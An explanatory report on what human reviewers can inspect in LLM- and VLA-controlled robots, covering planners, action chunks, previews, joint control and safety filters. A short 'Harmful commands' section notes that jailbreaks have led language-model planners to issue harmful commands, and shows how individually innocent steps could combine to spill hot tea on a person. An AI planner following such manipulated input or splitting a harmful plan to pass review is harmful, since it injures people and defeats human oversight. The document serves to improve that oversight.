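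The planner's text that a person reads is sometimes not what the robot runs. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a translation module turns that text into Python scripts, basic motor commands or calls to the robot's existing software. In this design, a person who approves the text has not checked the translation.

Tool calls are the planner's requests to other programs, such as the action policy. In the older system described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the planner can also search the web, and it instructs the action policy in ordinary language. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, gives the example of sorting rubbish, where the planner needs to look up the local recycling rules before telling the action policy what to put in each bin.

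A reviewer of tool calls sees which program the planner is using and the exact request it sent. This makes it easy to set different rules for different tools. The tea robot could look up the brewing time without approval, but wait for approval before each call that moves an arm. The reviewer would also need to see the search results, because a wrong answer from a website can lead to a wrong plan.

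### Subtasks in plain language

Subtasks written in ordinary words are the easiest planner output for most people to check. Physical Intelligence uses them in two systems from 2025. In Hi Robot, the planner is a vision-language model that writes a new short command every second, or as soon as the user speaks, and a separate VLA carries it out. π0.5 uses one network to write the next subtask and then produce the movements for it. In both systems, a person can read the same words that guide the movements.

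Most of Hi Robot's commands would repeat the one before, so the software could show a reviewer only the changes. The robot can also talk to the user, and this speech is separate from the command. A reviewer needs to see the command itself, because a remark like "I'll get your tea" does not specify which mug the robot is about to pick up.

A well-written subtask can still be wrong about the scene. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried OpenAI's GPT-4V as the planner for a robot that packed a bag. Every four seconds, the model received new camera images, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of 50 instructions. It usually went wrong after two or three sensible choices. In one case, it wrote that the robot had picked up the sponge and chose the instruction to put it in the bag, while the sponge was still on the table. In another test, after the researchers corrected the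 same mistake, it instructed the robot to lower a gripper that was already touching the table.

A reviewer who read only the text would probably have approved the instruction to put the sponge in the bag. Newer models plan much better than GPT-4V, but a reviewer still needs a current picture of the scene next to the instruction.

Better planners also change how much a reviewer can contribute. Google DeepMind classified the failed subtasks in its tests of long tasks, with two different models as the planner:

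| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Subtask ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action policy could not do the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| All failures | 44.5% | 22% |

A reviewer who caught every wrong instruction would have caught 57% of the failures with the general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 41% with the specialised one. The specialised planner made fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining failures had other causes.

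To catch a subtask that ends too early, the reviewer needs to know which steps the planner treats as complete. Gao and colleagues illustrate a task record with separate entries for choosing a mug, trying to grasp it and confirming a secure grasp. They point out that a gripper can close without holding anything. With a record like this, a reviewer could see that the tea robot was about to carry a mug it had only tried to grasp.

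A reviewer may change what the robot does just by tidying up the wording of a subtask. Huang and colleagues report that commands with the same meaning, such as "Pick up the red ball from the table" and "Grab the red ball off the table", can make a robot behave differently.

### Short motions and written reasoning

Some systems put individual movements into words. In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a 55-billion-parameter model to choose a short phrase, such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right", and then produce the exact movement that fits it. They call these phrases language motions. Software created more than 2,500 of them from records of the robot's movements. In the tea task, "grasp the mug" might become "move arm forward", then "rotate arm left", then "close gripper".

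A person reading a language motion learns the main direction of a movement, and the model fills in the rest from the scene. In one test, a robot following "move arm forward" also moved its hand towards a napkin dispenser and tilted the hand slightly for the grasp. In another, with the same phrase, the robot moved its hand slightly downwards and rotated the gripper, which kept it from hitting a cereal dispenser.

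People also find these motions hard to judge. Belkhale and colleagues found that people who labelled recorded movements by hand often got the direction wrong because of the camera angle, or misjudged when one motion ended and the next began. A live reviewer would probably do worse, because they would have to keep up with a moving robot.

A live reviewer would also have very little time. RT-H chooses a phrase at every step and predicts it one step ahead. Google's earlier model RT-2, which is the same size and has nearly the same delay, ran at 1 to 3 Hz. At that speed, each phrase is available between a third of a second and one second before the robot acts on it. A person could follow the phrases, because the same one often repeats, but could not approve each one in that time.

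The action policy in Gemini Robotics 1.5 mixes written reasoning with its movements, and in doing so takes over some of the planner's work. When the planner sends an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", the action policy might write a shorter step, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, which covers a few seconds of movement. It can also write more detailed motions, such as "move the gripper to the left".

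The reasoning text can show a change of plan as it happens. In one test, a humanoid robot was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The robot's next reasoning step was to pick up the bottle with its left hand. An observer could have read this before the hand reached the bottle.

Google DeepMind argues that such text lets people predict the robot's next steps and makes the robot safer, but calls its evidence for these benefits qualitative. Many of the passages in its examples contain 20 to 40 words. At four words a second, they would take 5 to 10 seconds to read, which is often longer than the movement they describe. A live reviewer would do better to read only the next step and leave the full text for an audit. The reasoning may also not match the movement that follows, a problem researchers have started to measure.

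### When the planner's output is not readable

A robot can have a separate planner whose output a reviewer cannot read. In Helix, for example, the planner passes the action policy a latent vector, which is a list of numbers. Figure trained the planner and the policy together, adjusting both to reduce errors in the robot's movements. This training encourages the planner to produce whatever numbers help the policy move the robot correctly, and it does not require those numbers to correspond to words.

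A person can still read the command that goes into Helix, but can't see how the planner has interpreted it. In one of Figure's demonstrations, the command was "Pick up the desert item" and the robot picked up a toy cactus. A reviewer could have approved the command without knowing which object the planner had chosen, because the choice became visible only when the hand began to move. A reviewer would have the same problem if someone told a tea robot of this type to fetch "my usual mug".

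A planner that uses vectors internally can still produce readable output. The planner in *Yell At Your Robot* also computes a vector, but it then compares that vector with those of commands from its training data and sends the closest command to the action policy, so a person can read what the policy receives. Software could similarly show the sentence closest to a Helix vector, but the policy would still act on the full vector, including anything the sentence left out.

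Developers have a reason to avoid text because language models write it one piece at a time, which delays the robot's movement. At 50 pieces a second, a 40-piece passage of reasoning adds 0.8 seconds. Fast-ThinkAct, a system from NVIDIA and academic researchers published in January 2026, replaces most of this text with a short series of latent vectors. Its developers report up to 89% lower latency than earlier VLAs that reason in words, while keeping the ability to plan long tasks and recover from failures.

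Fast-ThinkAct also trains a language model to translate the vectors back into text. This could help with an audit, but the translation may be incomplete or wrong, and producing it during operation would use up some of the time saved.

Generating text does not always make a robot much slower. Running RT-H's two stages one after the other would have doubled its computing time. Belkhale and colleagues had the model predict each phrase one step early, so both stages could run at the same time, with almost the same delay as a model that skips the phrases.

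Readable output can help the robot as well as the reviewer. When Belkhale and colleagues replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number, the robot did much worse. Shi and colleagues also got worse results when they replaced sentences with numbered labels. They suggest that the wording helps the network recognise similar instructions. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share most of their words, while labels such as 12 and 845 don't show that similarity. Neither test compared words with learned latent vectors like those in Helix, so these results don't show that text would work better than such vectors.

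### What happens when people step in

Researchers have let people change a planner's output in several experiments, mainly to make robots more successful. In the RT-H experiments, a person watched the robot and pressed a key to take over choosing its motions. The person could type a phrase or use a shortcut key, and the model turned the phrase into a movement. The system then prompted the person at regular intervals to enter a new phrase, keep the old one or hand control back. It could also display the phrase the model had chosen, so the person knew what the robot was about to do.

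Belkhale and colleagues tested RT-H on eight kitchen tasks, such as closing a jar of pistachios, with ten trials of each. It succeeded in 40% of trials on its own, and nearly every time when a person corrected its motions as needed. Often, only one or two stages of a task needed correction. People usually stepped in when they expected a failure or had just seen one.

The researchers then trained the model on 30 corrected attempts at each task, 240 in all, and its success rate without help rose from 40% to 63%. For comparison, they corrected RT-2 by steering the arm directly with a virtual-reality controller and trained it on the same number of attempts. Its success rate fell from 25% to 13%. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that the steered movements differed too much from what the model had already learned, whereas the corrections in words still used the model's own movements.

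However, the person's control was limited. If someone typed "move arm left" to bring the hand over a bowl and the robot overshot, they could only type another phrase and try again. The training set left out attempts that failed despite corrections, so it can't show how often a person stepped in without success.

*Yell At Your Robot* let people correct a robot by speaking to it. The robot had two arms with 14 joint targets in total, like the tea robot. Its planner chose a new command every four seconds. A person watching could say "stop" and then give a correction, such as "move to the left", which temporarily replaced the planner's command. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics.

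The robot had to pack three objects into a bag, make a bag of trail mix, and clean sweets off a plate. Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials for each evaluation and measured success at each stage of a task. Corrections during the task raised success by 25 to 50 percentage points in bag packing, 30 to 45 in the trail mix task and 15 to 25 in plate cleaning. After they retrained the planner on recorded corrections, the robot's success without help was 20 to 45 points higher than before in bag packing, 15 to 20 in the trail mix task and 15 to 25 in plate cleaning. With only 20 trials, a gain of 15 points can mean three more successes, so the smaller improvements are uncertain.

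The retraining data contained 2,028 segments with spoken corrections for bag packing, 292 for the trail mix and 348 for the plate. Shi and colleagues collected them over two or three rounds. These totals don't show how often people stepped in per attempt. The recordings included the two seconds before each interruption, to allow for the person's reaction time.

Most of these corrections came after the robot had started to do something wrong, but a few came earlier. In the trail mix task, for instance, a person could tell the robot to adjust the scoop before it poured nuts onto the table. A reviewer of the tea robot would do something similar before the robot hands over a hot drink. The robot that received live corrections still failed fairly often, because its action policy could not always do what the person asked.

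In the same project, the researchers also replaced the planner with a fixed plan, the best sequence of commands from earlier runs, and success fell by up to 30 percentage points. The fixed plan could not respond when a grasp failed or an object slipped. If a person approves the whole tea plan at the start, the robot therefore needs permission to repeat or change steps, and someone has to decide which changes require a new approval.

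*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a surgical robot with a planner that gives instructions in words to a policy that moves the instruments. The robot accepts spoken commands such as "grab the gallbladder head" and corrections such as "move the left arm a bit to the left", and learns from them, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*.

The robot carried out 17 steps of gallbladder removal, including placing clips and cutting, on eight pig gallbladders outside the animals' bodies. It succeeded on all eight without human intervention. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the researchers also changed the robot's starting position and added blood-like dyes that altered the look of the tissue. The results are impressive, but eight is a small sample. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders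 would still succeed on all eight in about one of every 20 such tests.

In SRT-H, people acted mainly as teachers, correcting the robot during development but not in the final tests. In the other two projects, people reviewed the robot's behaviour when they interrupted it, and taught it when the researchers used their corrections for training. All three projects measured whether the robot completed its task. To find out how well people review plans, researchers would also need to insert bad commands among good ones, then count how many bad ones the reviewers catch and how many good ones they reject.

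### Harmful commands

Huang and colleagues' survey describes how jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past a language model's safeguards, have made language-model planners issue harmful commands to robots. A reviewer can catch such a command if the planner states it in plain language. "Pour the tea on the person" would stand out in a list of six subtasks, even to someone who knows nothing about robots. If the planner passed on only a latent vector, the reviewer would see nothing unusual until the robot moved.

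A reviewer could easily miss a harmful plan if every step looks ordinary. Suppose the planner proposes "put the mug on the arm of the chair" and, ten seconds later, "push the table towards the chair". Either step could be part of serving tea, but together they could tip a hot drink into someone's lap. A person who approves the steps one at a time may have forgotten the mug when the second request arrives. Showing the whole plan at once makes the connection easier to notice.

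Even a single step can be safe in one place and dangerous in another, so a reviewer has to look at where the robot is to judge it. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which may be safe in an open space but disastrous near a cliff or a person.

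## What can a person inspect at the action policy?

Most action policies output numbers instead of words. An action chunk is a table with one row for each future step and one column for each joint. The tea robot's chunks have 50 rows and 14 columns, so each one holds 700 numbers and covers one second of movement. While the right hand reaches for the mug, part of the table might look like this:

| Step | Time from now | Shoulder | Elbow | Last wrist joint | 11 other joints |
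|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 41.2° | 87.5° | 3.0° | … |
| 2 | 0.04 s | 41.5° | 87.1° | 3.1° | … |
| 25 | 0.50 s | 48.6° | 77.0° | 5.6° | … |
| 50 | 1.00 s | 56.2° | 66.5° | 8.3° | … |

A person can tell from these columns that the shoulder is lifting and the elbow is straightening. Working out where the hand will end up is much harder, because that depends on all seven joint angles and the lengths of the arm's parts. When the hand is stretched out 70 cm from the shoulder, one extra degree at the shoulder moves it about 1.2 cm, while one extra degree at the last wrist joint may only turn it on the spot. An arm with seven joints can also hold its hand in the same place with the elbow high or low, so two very different rows can describe the same grasp.

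The numbers mean different things in different systems. The π0.5 policy that Kim and colleagues trained outputs absolute joint angles. In some of the tests in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026), a simulated arm takes seven numbers per step, which set the velocity of the hand and the gripper's command. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that writes each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, on a scale that runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data. A reader would need to know that scale to tell whether 200 is a gentle movement or a fast one.

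Even a person who could read the table perfectly could not tell from it whether the movement is safe. The same 700 numbers could bring the hand to the mug's handle or, if the policy missed a hot kettle that someone had just put down in the way, into the kettle. Software can find some faults in the numbers alone, such as an angle beyond a joint's limit, but a reviewer needs to see the movement and the scene together.

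### Stopping between chunks

A robot can execute its chunks synchronously or asynchronously. In synchronous execution, it carries out some actions, stops, and waits for the network to compute the next chunk from new images. In asynchronous execution, the network computes the next chunk while the robot is still moving.

The pauses in synchronous execution are an obvious opportunity for review because the robot is already standing still. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a common version in which the robot carries out 25 actions and then pauses. At 50 Hz, each pause comes after half a second of movement. With a 3-second review at every pause, the tea robot's minute of movement would include 120 reviews and take seven minutes.

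The pauses may also make the robot worse at its task, because the policy learned from demonstrations without pauses and stopping changes how the robot moves. Even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses from the total time, a robot that computed its chunks while moving finished tasks sooner than one that stopped, apparently because it made fewer mistakes and retried less.

Pausing can fail completely when the scene is moving. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026), a report by the Motubrain team on its own two-armed robot, compares pausing with several asynchronous methods. The table includes the method that did best overall, which trains the network to continue from actions the robot is already committed to.

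| Task | Score with pauses | Score without pauses | Time with pauses | Time without pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick five objects off a moving conveyor | 20 | 96 | not compared here | 61 s |
| Put a block into a slot | 72.5 | 70 | 19 s | 12 s |
| Put food into a microwave | 96 | 96 | 85 s | 69 s |

Each score is out of 100 and averages only five trials, so the small difference in the second row means little. The conveyor result is more convincing. The objects kept moving while the robot waited for the network and could not respond. Human review would make each wait longer, so it would probably cause the same problem on a conveyor, or in a kitchen where a child is reaching for the mug.

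### Real-time chunking

Asynchronous execution can make the arm jerk when it switches chunks, especially if the new chunk follows a different route from the previous one. In an example from Black and colleagues, one chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the next takes it under. Averaging the two to smooth the switch could send the arm into the obstacle.

Their solution is real-time chunking, which makes each new chunk continue from the old one, as NebulaVLA also does. Write $H$ for the number of actions in a chunk and $k$ for the number that the robot carries out before it switches, as before, and $D$ for the delay in whole control steps. With $H = 50$, $k = 25$ and a delay of 6, the method works like this:

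1. When the robot has used the first 25 actions of its chunk, a background process takes the newest images. The old chunk has 25 actions left.
2. The process predicts how long the computation will take. To be cautious, it uses the longest of the last ten delays, in this case six steps.
3. It freezes the next six actions, because the robot will have carried them out by the time the new chunk is ready.
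4. The network builds the new chunk from random numbers in five passes. In each pass, the method pulls the first six actions towards the frozen ones at full strength. It pulls the next 19 towards the old chunk too, but less strongly the further ahead they are. The last 25 lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the network can choose them freely.
5. As soon as the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it, skips the six actions whose time has passed, and records the actual delay.

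The researchers call step 4 inpainting, after a technique for filling in a missing part of a picture.

Real-time chunking was tested on robots with two six-joint arms and two grippers, in six tasks that included folding clothes and lighting a candle with a match. It worked just as well with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay, which brought the total delay to as much as about 16 steps. The robot that paused got steadily slower as the delay increased. A third method, which averaged overlapping chunks, shook the arms so much at these delays that the robot's protective stop switched it off.

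The method has a strict limit on delay:

$$D \le k \le H - D$$

The first part holds because the process computes one chunk at a time, so at least $D$ steps pass between the start of one computation and the start of the next. The second part holds because the old chunk must still contain $D$ actions for the robot to carry out while it waits. Together, they limit the delay to half the chunk, which is 25 steps, or half a second, for 50 actions at 50 Hz. A robot that worked on several chunks at once could avoid the first part, but the old chunk would still run out in less than a second.

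### What remains for a reviewer

If a person had to approve each chunk before the robot switched to it, the review would add to the delay. The network's computation already uses part of the half second. The table shows how much of it would remain for review, using one measurement by Black and colleagues and two estimates by Agouzoul for the similar model π0.

| Where the policy runs | Delay without review | Time left for review |
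|---|---|---|
| On the robot's own processor (estimate) | 53 ms | 447 ms |
| On a nearby workstation, for a mobile robot (measured) | 139 ms | 361 ms |
| On a slow cloud server over 4G (estimate) | 273 ms | 227 ms |

This is enough time to press a button when a target appears, which takes about 213 milliseconds, but not for the simple two-button choice that took 550 milliseconds. It is also too little time to make a deliberate decision about a robot's movement.

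The practical limit may be lower still. Agouzoul tested real-time chunking in simulation with a smaller VLA and chunks of 50 actions. The success rate fell from about 75% without delay to about 20% with a delay of 20 steps, even though that delay is below the formal limit for chunks of that length. These tests were harder in one respect, because the simulated robot carried out all 50 actions of each chunk before using a new one. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the method that prepares the policy for delays during training. This version reduced the average latency from 135 to 108 milliseconds, but the researchers trained it only for delays of up to 200 milliseconds.

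A developer could make the chunks longer. To fit a 3-second review on top of the mobile robot's 139 milliseconds, a chunk would need about 314 actions covering 6.3 seconds. But then the robot would carry out some actions based on images more than six seconds old.

Reviewers would also see many actions that the robot never carries out. In the example with a delay of six steps, the time for the first six of the 50 actions has passed when the chunk is ready. The robot carries out the following 25, and a new chunk replaces the last 19. The first action the robot carries out takes effect almost immediately and the last about half a second later, so even an attentive reviewer would mostly see actions as they happen.

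Some systems change the actions again after that point. One method in Agouzoul's comparison adds a small network that corrects each action using the latest image. With a delay of 20 steps, this kept success at about 58%, so developers have a good reason to use it. But a person who approved the original chunk would not have seen the corrections.

*StairVLA* (Yuan, Qi and colleagues, 2026) splits the work in a similar way. A large network sketches 32 steps, and a small one finishes them five at a time using new images. This reduced the average computing time per chunk from 115 to 44 milliseconds in simulated tasks. The sketch, which is almost finished when the small network receives it, would give a reviewer an earlier look at the movement. But the final actions also depend on images the cameras haven't taken yet.

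### Paths on the camera image

A picture of the movement is much easier to check than a table of angles. The simplest way to make one is to calculate the hand's position from the joint angles in each row and draw the positions as a line over the camera image. The calculation takes well under a millisecond. The line shows the movement that the chunk specifies, but only for the next second, so it may end before the hand reaches the mug.

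Other systems draw the path first and generate the movements from it. In *HAMSTER*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model to draw the route of the robot's hand over a camera image. The line changes colour to show the order of the movement, and circles mark where the gripper opens and closes. A smaller policy uses this picture to produce the actions. For the tea robot, the picture could show the whole route from the counter to the mug and up again before the arm moves.

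The model runs only once or a few times per task, so its speed matters less, and a person could review the path while the robot waits without having to stop it every half second. However, if someone moves the mug, the path still leads to the old position until the model draws a new one.

The *MolmoAct* model draws a much rougher path, with at most five points. The first is the hand's current position, the last is its expected position at the end of the task, and up to three more are evenly spaced in time between them. The robot recordings that Lee and colleagues collected average 112 steps, so five points would be about 28 steps apart at the start of a task. The model then generates eight actions, which cover less than a third of the first segment. A reviewer sees where the hand should end up, but very little of how it gets there.

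The model also has to write about 100 pieces of output describing the depth of the scene before it can draw the path. At the 50 pieces a second assumed earlier for written reasoning, this would take two seconds. Writing eight actions of seven numbers each would then take about another second. A person could look at the path during that second, before the first movement.

People can also draw a path themselves, and the model generates movements to follow it. Lee and colleagues argue that this is more precise than language, which is vague about distances and end points. A person who wanted the tea robot to avoid the kettle could draw a path around it instead of describing the detour.

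A flat drawing leaves out a great deal:

- Depth is missing, because each point in the image corresponds to a whole line of possible positions in the room. A path that appears to end at the mug could end in front of it or behind it.
- The drawing follows the hand and not the rest of the arm, so the elbow could knock over a glass while the hand follows the approved line exactly.
- It does not show how hard the gripper squeezes or how the hand turns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their paths cannot communicate force or rotation. For a full mug, those are the details that decide whether the tea stays in it.
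- Small detours may disappear. *HAMSTER*'s training paths could exceed 100 steps, so the researchers simplified them into fewer points.

The picture that is clearest to a person may not be the best input for the policy. With one policy, Li and colleagues found that the robot completed seven of ten trials when they drew the path over the camera image, and all ten when the policy received the path as a separate picture.

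### Simulated runs and predicted video

A simulator can show the whole arm from any angle and find collisions that aren't visible in a flat drawing. If it already has a three-dimensional model of the kitchen, it can usually replay one second of joint movement in much less than a second. To look further ahead, the simulator also has to produce artificial camera images, which the policy needs to choose its next chunk.

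The preview is only as accurate as the simulator's model of the kitchen. It relies on estimates of the mug's weight and the friction of its handle, and a small error in either can make the preview wrong about whether the mug slips. An object the cameras missed won't appear in the simulation, so the reviewer could watch a safe run just before the real arm hits it.

Chance also affects what the robot does, because the policies in the real-time chunking papers build each chunk from random numbers. The same policy can therefore choose different routes from the same images. The tea robot might reach around the left side of the kettle in the simulation and the right side in the real kitchen. To avoid this, the robot would have to save the simulated actions and repeat them exactly, which would stop it from adapting to anything new.

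A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, often as video. In January 2026, the robot company 1X announced a system that uses a world model to control its humanoid, NEO. The model generates a short video of the robot doing the task, starting from the current camera view, and a second network computes the movements needed to reproduce it. The video is generated before the robot moves, so a person could in principle watch it first.

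World action models generate video and movements together. The model in *World Action Models in Real Time* predicts 24 steps at 10 Hz, or 2.4 seconds. The median delay from taking the picture to sending the command was 0.8 seconds, so 1.6 seconds of the prediction remain when the actions are ready. Preparing the video for a person to watch could take longer.

A reviewer would also need 2.4 seconds to watch 2.4 seconds of movement on video at normal speed, plus perhaps half a second to decide. If the robot waited for each review, it would be moving only about 45% of the time. Faster playback would shorten the wait but make a brief slip of the fingers easier to miss. A still image with a line on it takes only a glance to understand.

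Video previews could also give people too much confidence. A generated video may look realistic but be physically wrong, for example by showing a mug that stays upright in a grip too weak to hold it. The video does not show contact force, and the hand may hide the handle as it closes. When a model generates the video and the actions together, nothing guarantees that the two match.

The table compares these previews. The times for the two drawn paths assume 50 pieces of output a second and, for *HAMSTER*, a path of ten points with 15 pieces per point.

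| Preview | Time to generate | How far it looks ahead | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand positions calculated from the chunk | under 1 ms | 1 s | force, objects in the way |
| *HAMSTER* path | about 3 s | the whole task or a large part of it | depth, force, rotation, the rest of the arm |
| *MolmoAct* path | about 2 s | to the end of the task | the same, and most of the route between points |
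| Simulated replay of one chunk | usually under 1 s | 1 s | unseen objects, true weight and friction |
| Video from the world action model | 0.8 s for the actions, possibly more for the video | 2.4 s | force, anything outside the view |

### How well people spot errors in previews

A preview helps only if people notice when something is wrong with it. In 2017, Eric Rosen, David Whitney and colleagues at Brown University tested this by asking 32 people to judge whether a robot arm's planned movements would hit blocks on a table. In some trials, participants wore a mixed-reality headset that displayed the planned movement over their view of the real robot. They were 16% more accurate with the headset than with the next-best display, and took 62% less time.

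This suggests that the form of a preview matters a lot. But a 62% reduction would only shorten the assumed 3-second review to about 1.1 seconds, still more than twice the limit for real-time chunking. The participants also knew they were looking for collisions, while someone checking the tea robot would also have to watch for the wrong mug, a poor grip and a spill. Most of the robot's movements would be fine, which makes it harder to stay alert.

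The experiment did not involve a VLA, and its results may not carry over to one. The VLA studies described here measured task success, speed, smoothness or which behaviour people preferred, but not how often a viewer would catch a bad chunk. To find out, researchers could mix bad previews in with good ones, as they could with planner commands, and also time each decision.

### Taking over by remote control

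A reviewer judges the policy's action chunks and either lets them run or stops them. An operator who takes over the robot instead discards the policy's output and supplies new movement targets, for example with a controller that copies their hand movements. When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, it offered remote operators for chores the robot had not yet learned.

An operator can take over and complete a task without seeing the action chunk that caused the problem. A high rate of successful takeovers is therefore evidence that people can control the robot, but not that they could have spotted the bad movement in advance. *MolmoAct*'s hand-drawn paths fall between takeover and advance review, because the person replaces the route while the policy still produces the movements.

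When a person rejects a chunk, the robot has no next movement, so it needs a safe way to wait. It can then request another chunk from the policy. Because the policy starts from new random numbers, the new chunk may follow a better route or repeat the same mistake. If the policy keeps failing, the person has to take over or give a different instruction.

The robot also needs to clear its old chunk when the operator hands back control. By then, the arm may be far from the position the remaining actions were planned for. With real-time chunking, leaving those actions in memory would also pull the next chunk back towards the movement the operator had just rejected.

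## What can a person inspect at the joint controller?

A joint controller issues a new set of motor commands about every millisecond, so a person can't check them one at a time. People can examine the controller's design before the robot runs, set limits for software to enforce, press a stop button, and read the records afterwards.

### One millisecond of control

The German company Franka Robotics describes this layer in detail because researchers connect their own controllers to its seven-joint arms. One cycle works roughly like this:

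1. The arm sends its current state, which includes the angle, speed and torque of each joint and an estimate of the outside forces on the arm.
2. The researcher's program compares this state with the target and computes a command, such as a torque or a position for each joint. It has less than about 300 microseconds to do so.
3. The arm's software checks the command against its limits. If the command is a torque, the software adds enough to offset gravity and friction.
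4. The motors apply the result, and the next cycle begins.

Halfway through its reach for the mug, the tea robot has a shoulder target of 48.6°. Suppose the joint is at 48.1° and moving towards the target at 15° a second. With a stiffness of 600 newton-metres per radian and a damping of 10 newton-metre-seconds per radian, the torque rule gives 5.2 newton-metres towards the target and subtracts 2.6 for damping, leaving a net torque of 2.6 newton-metres.

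A reviewer can't tell from the 2.6 alone whether the movement is safe, just as they can't from the numbers in an action chunk. Logs are more useful, because a program can save the arm's state in every cycle for someone to study after an accident. The tea robot's log for one minute would contain 840,000 motor commands. Reading them at four a second would take 58 hours, so an investigator would plot them and look for sudden changes. If the tea spilled, a jump in the estimated outside force would suggest that the arm had hit something.

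The log can also help a person tell a bad target from a controller that failed to follow a good one. Franka's arm reports the values it used, which may differ from those the program sent. When a message is lost, for example, the software fills the gap by assuming constant acceleration or torque. It stops the arm after 20 milliseconds without messages.

### Limits on speed, force and distance

The simplest automatic checks compare a number with a fixed limit. Franka's software does this for each joint's position, speed, acceleration and jerk, and for how quickly the torque changes. It calculates speed from the difference between consecutive targets. If a target jumps by 1° in a millisecond, the implied speed is 1,000° a second, and the software stops the movement.

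The arm also stops when its estimate of the outside force exceeds a threshold. A user has to raise that threshold before the arm can grasp objects or push against a surface, because contact would otherwise stop it. But a threshold high enough for lifting a heavy pan also allows a harder push against a person. Franka Robotics warns that these monitoring features don't meet any safety norm and are only meant to help researchers.

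Another limit keeps the robot far enough from people that it can stop before they meet. A simplified version of the required distance is

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + b + c$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ the time the robot takes to react, $t_s$ the time it then takes to stop, $b$ its braking distance and $c$ a margin for sensor errors. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot's hand moves at 1 m/s, and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly in another 0.3. The person covers 0.64 m in that time and the hand 0.25 m, so the robot needs a distance of 0.89 m plus the margin.

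The tea robot can keep this distance while it works at the counter, but not while it hands over the mug. During the handover, it has to move slowly and rely on a force limit.

### Control barrier functions

A fixed speed limit is crude, because a speed that is safe in the middle of the room may be too fast next to a wall. A control barrier function lets the limit depend on the situation. Engineers choose a safety margin $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, and then require

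$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The left side is how fast the margin changes, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it may shrink. If $h$ is the distance to a wall and $\alpha$ is 2 per second, a hand 10 cm away may approach at no more than 20 cm/s. The limit is 100 cm/s at 50 cm and 2 cm/s at 1 cm. A hand that starts 10 cm away and always moves as fast as the rule allows would be 1.4 cm from the wall after a second, and in theory would never touch it.

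A safety filter applies this rule to each movement command the policy outputs, and changes the command only as much as the rule requires. Suppose the command is to move the hand towards the wall at 0.5 m/s and along it at 0.3 m/s. If the hand is 0.1 m from the wall, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

A person can review this rule in advance, since it consists of a definition of $h$, a value of $\alpha$ and a list of things to avoid. The choice of $\alpha$ matters because a larger value can require harder braking. With a value of 10, the same hand could approach at 1 m/s and would have to brake at 10 m/s², about the acceleration of gravity. With a value of 2, it would have to brake at 0.4 m/s². If the motors can't brake hard enough, the hand can hit the wall despite the rule.

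### Tests on VLA policies

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested such a filter on the π0.5 policy. Before each run, a vision-language model named an object that the robot should leave alone. Other software found this hazard in the camera images and enclosed it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Five more ellipsoids covered the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm, and the filter was meant to keep them all away from the hazard. Every five steps, it tracked the hazard's position with a fast image-processing method.

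The simulated tests had one condition with a still hazard and five with a hazard moving at 5 cm a second. Each condition had 624 runs. Agarwal counted a disturbance whenever the robot shifted the hazard by more than about a millimetre.

| Result | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: hazard disturbed | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Simulation: robot directly touched the hazard | 53.9% | 13.2% |
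| Simulation: task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Simulation: task completed without disturbing the hazard | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Physical arm: touched the hazard | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs |
| Physical arm: task completed | 13 of 16 runs | 11 of 16 runs |

The filter helped, but the robot still disturbed the hazard in more than a quarter of simulated runs. Better perception would prevent only some of these disturbances. In the condition where the hazard moved furthest, the rate fell from 22.4% to 18.4% when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator.

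The mathematical guarantee assumes a stationary hazard, perfect measurements and continuous control, and the real system has none of these. The system's ellipsoids also leave out the elbow and upper arm. When no movement satisfies the rule, the software carries out the policy's original request, which is a serious weakness. In six runs of one condition, the vision-language model gave the wrong name and the filter guarded a different object.

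*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that makes an emergency stop when it finds no safe movement. It guards only the robot's hand, and it treats every object as an obstacle except the one the policy is reaching for, which it identifies from the policy's internal activity. With moving obstacles, the filter cut collisions from about 76% of simulated runs to 27%, averaged over four groups of tasks. A filter that located the obstacle only once, at the start, still had collisions in 71% of runs.

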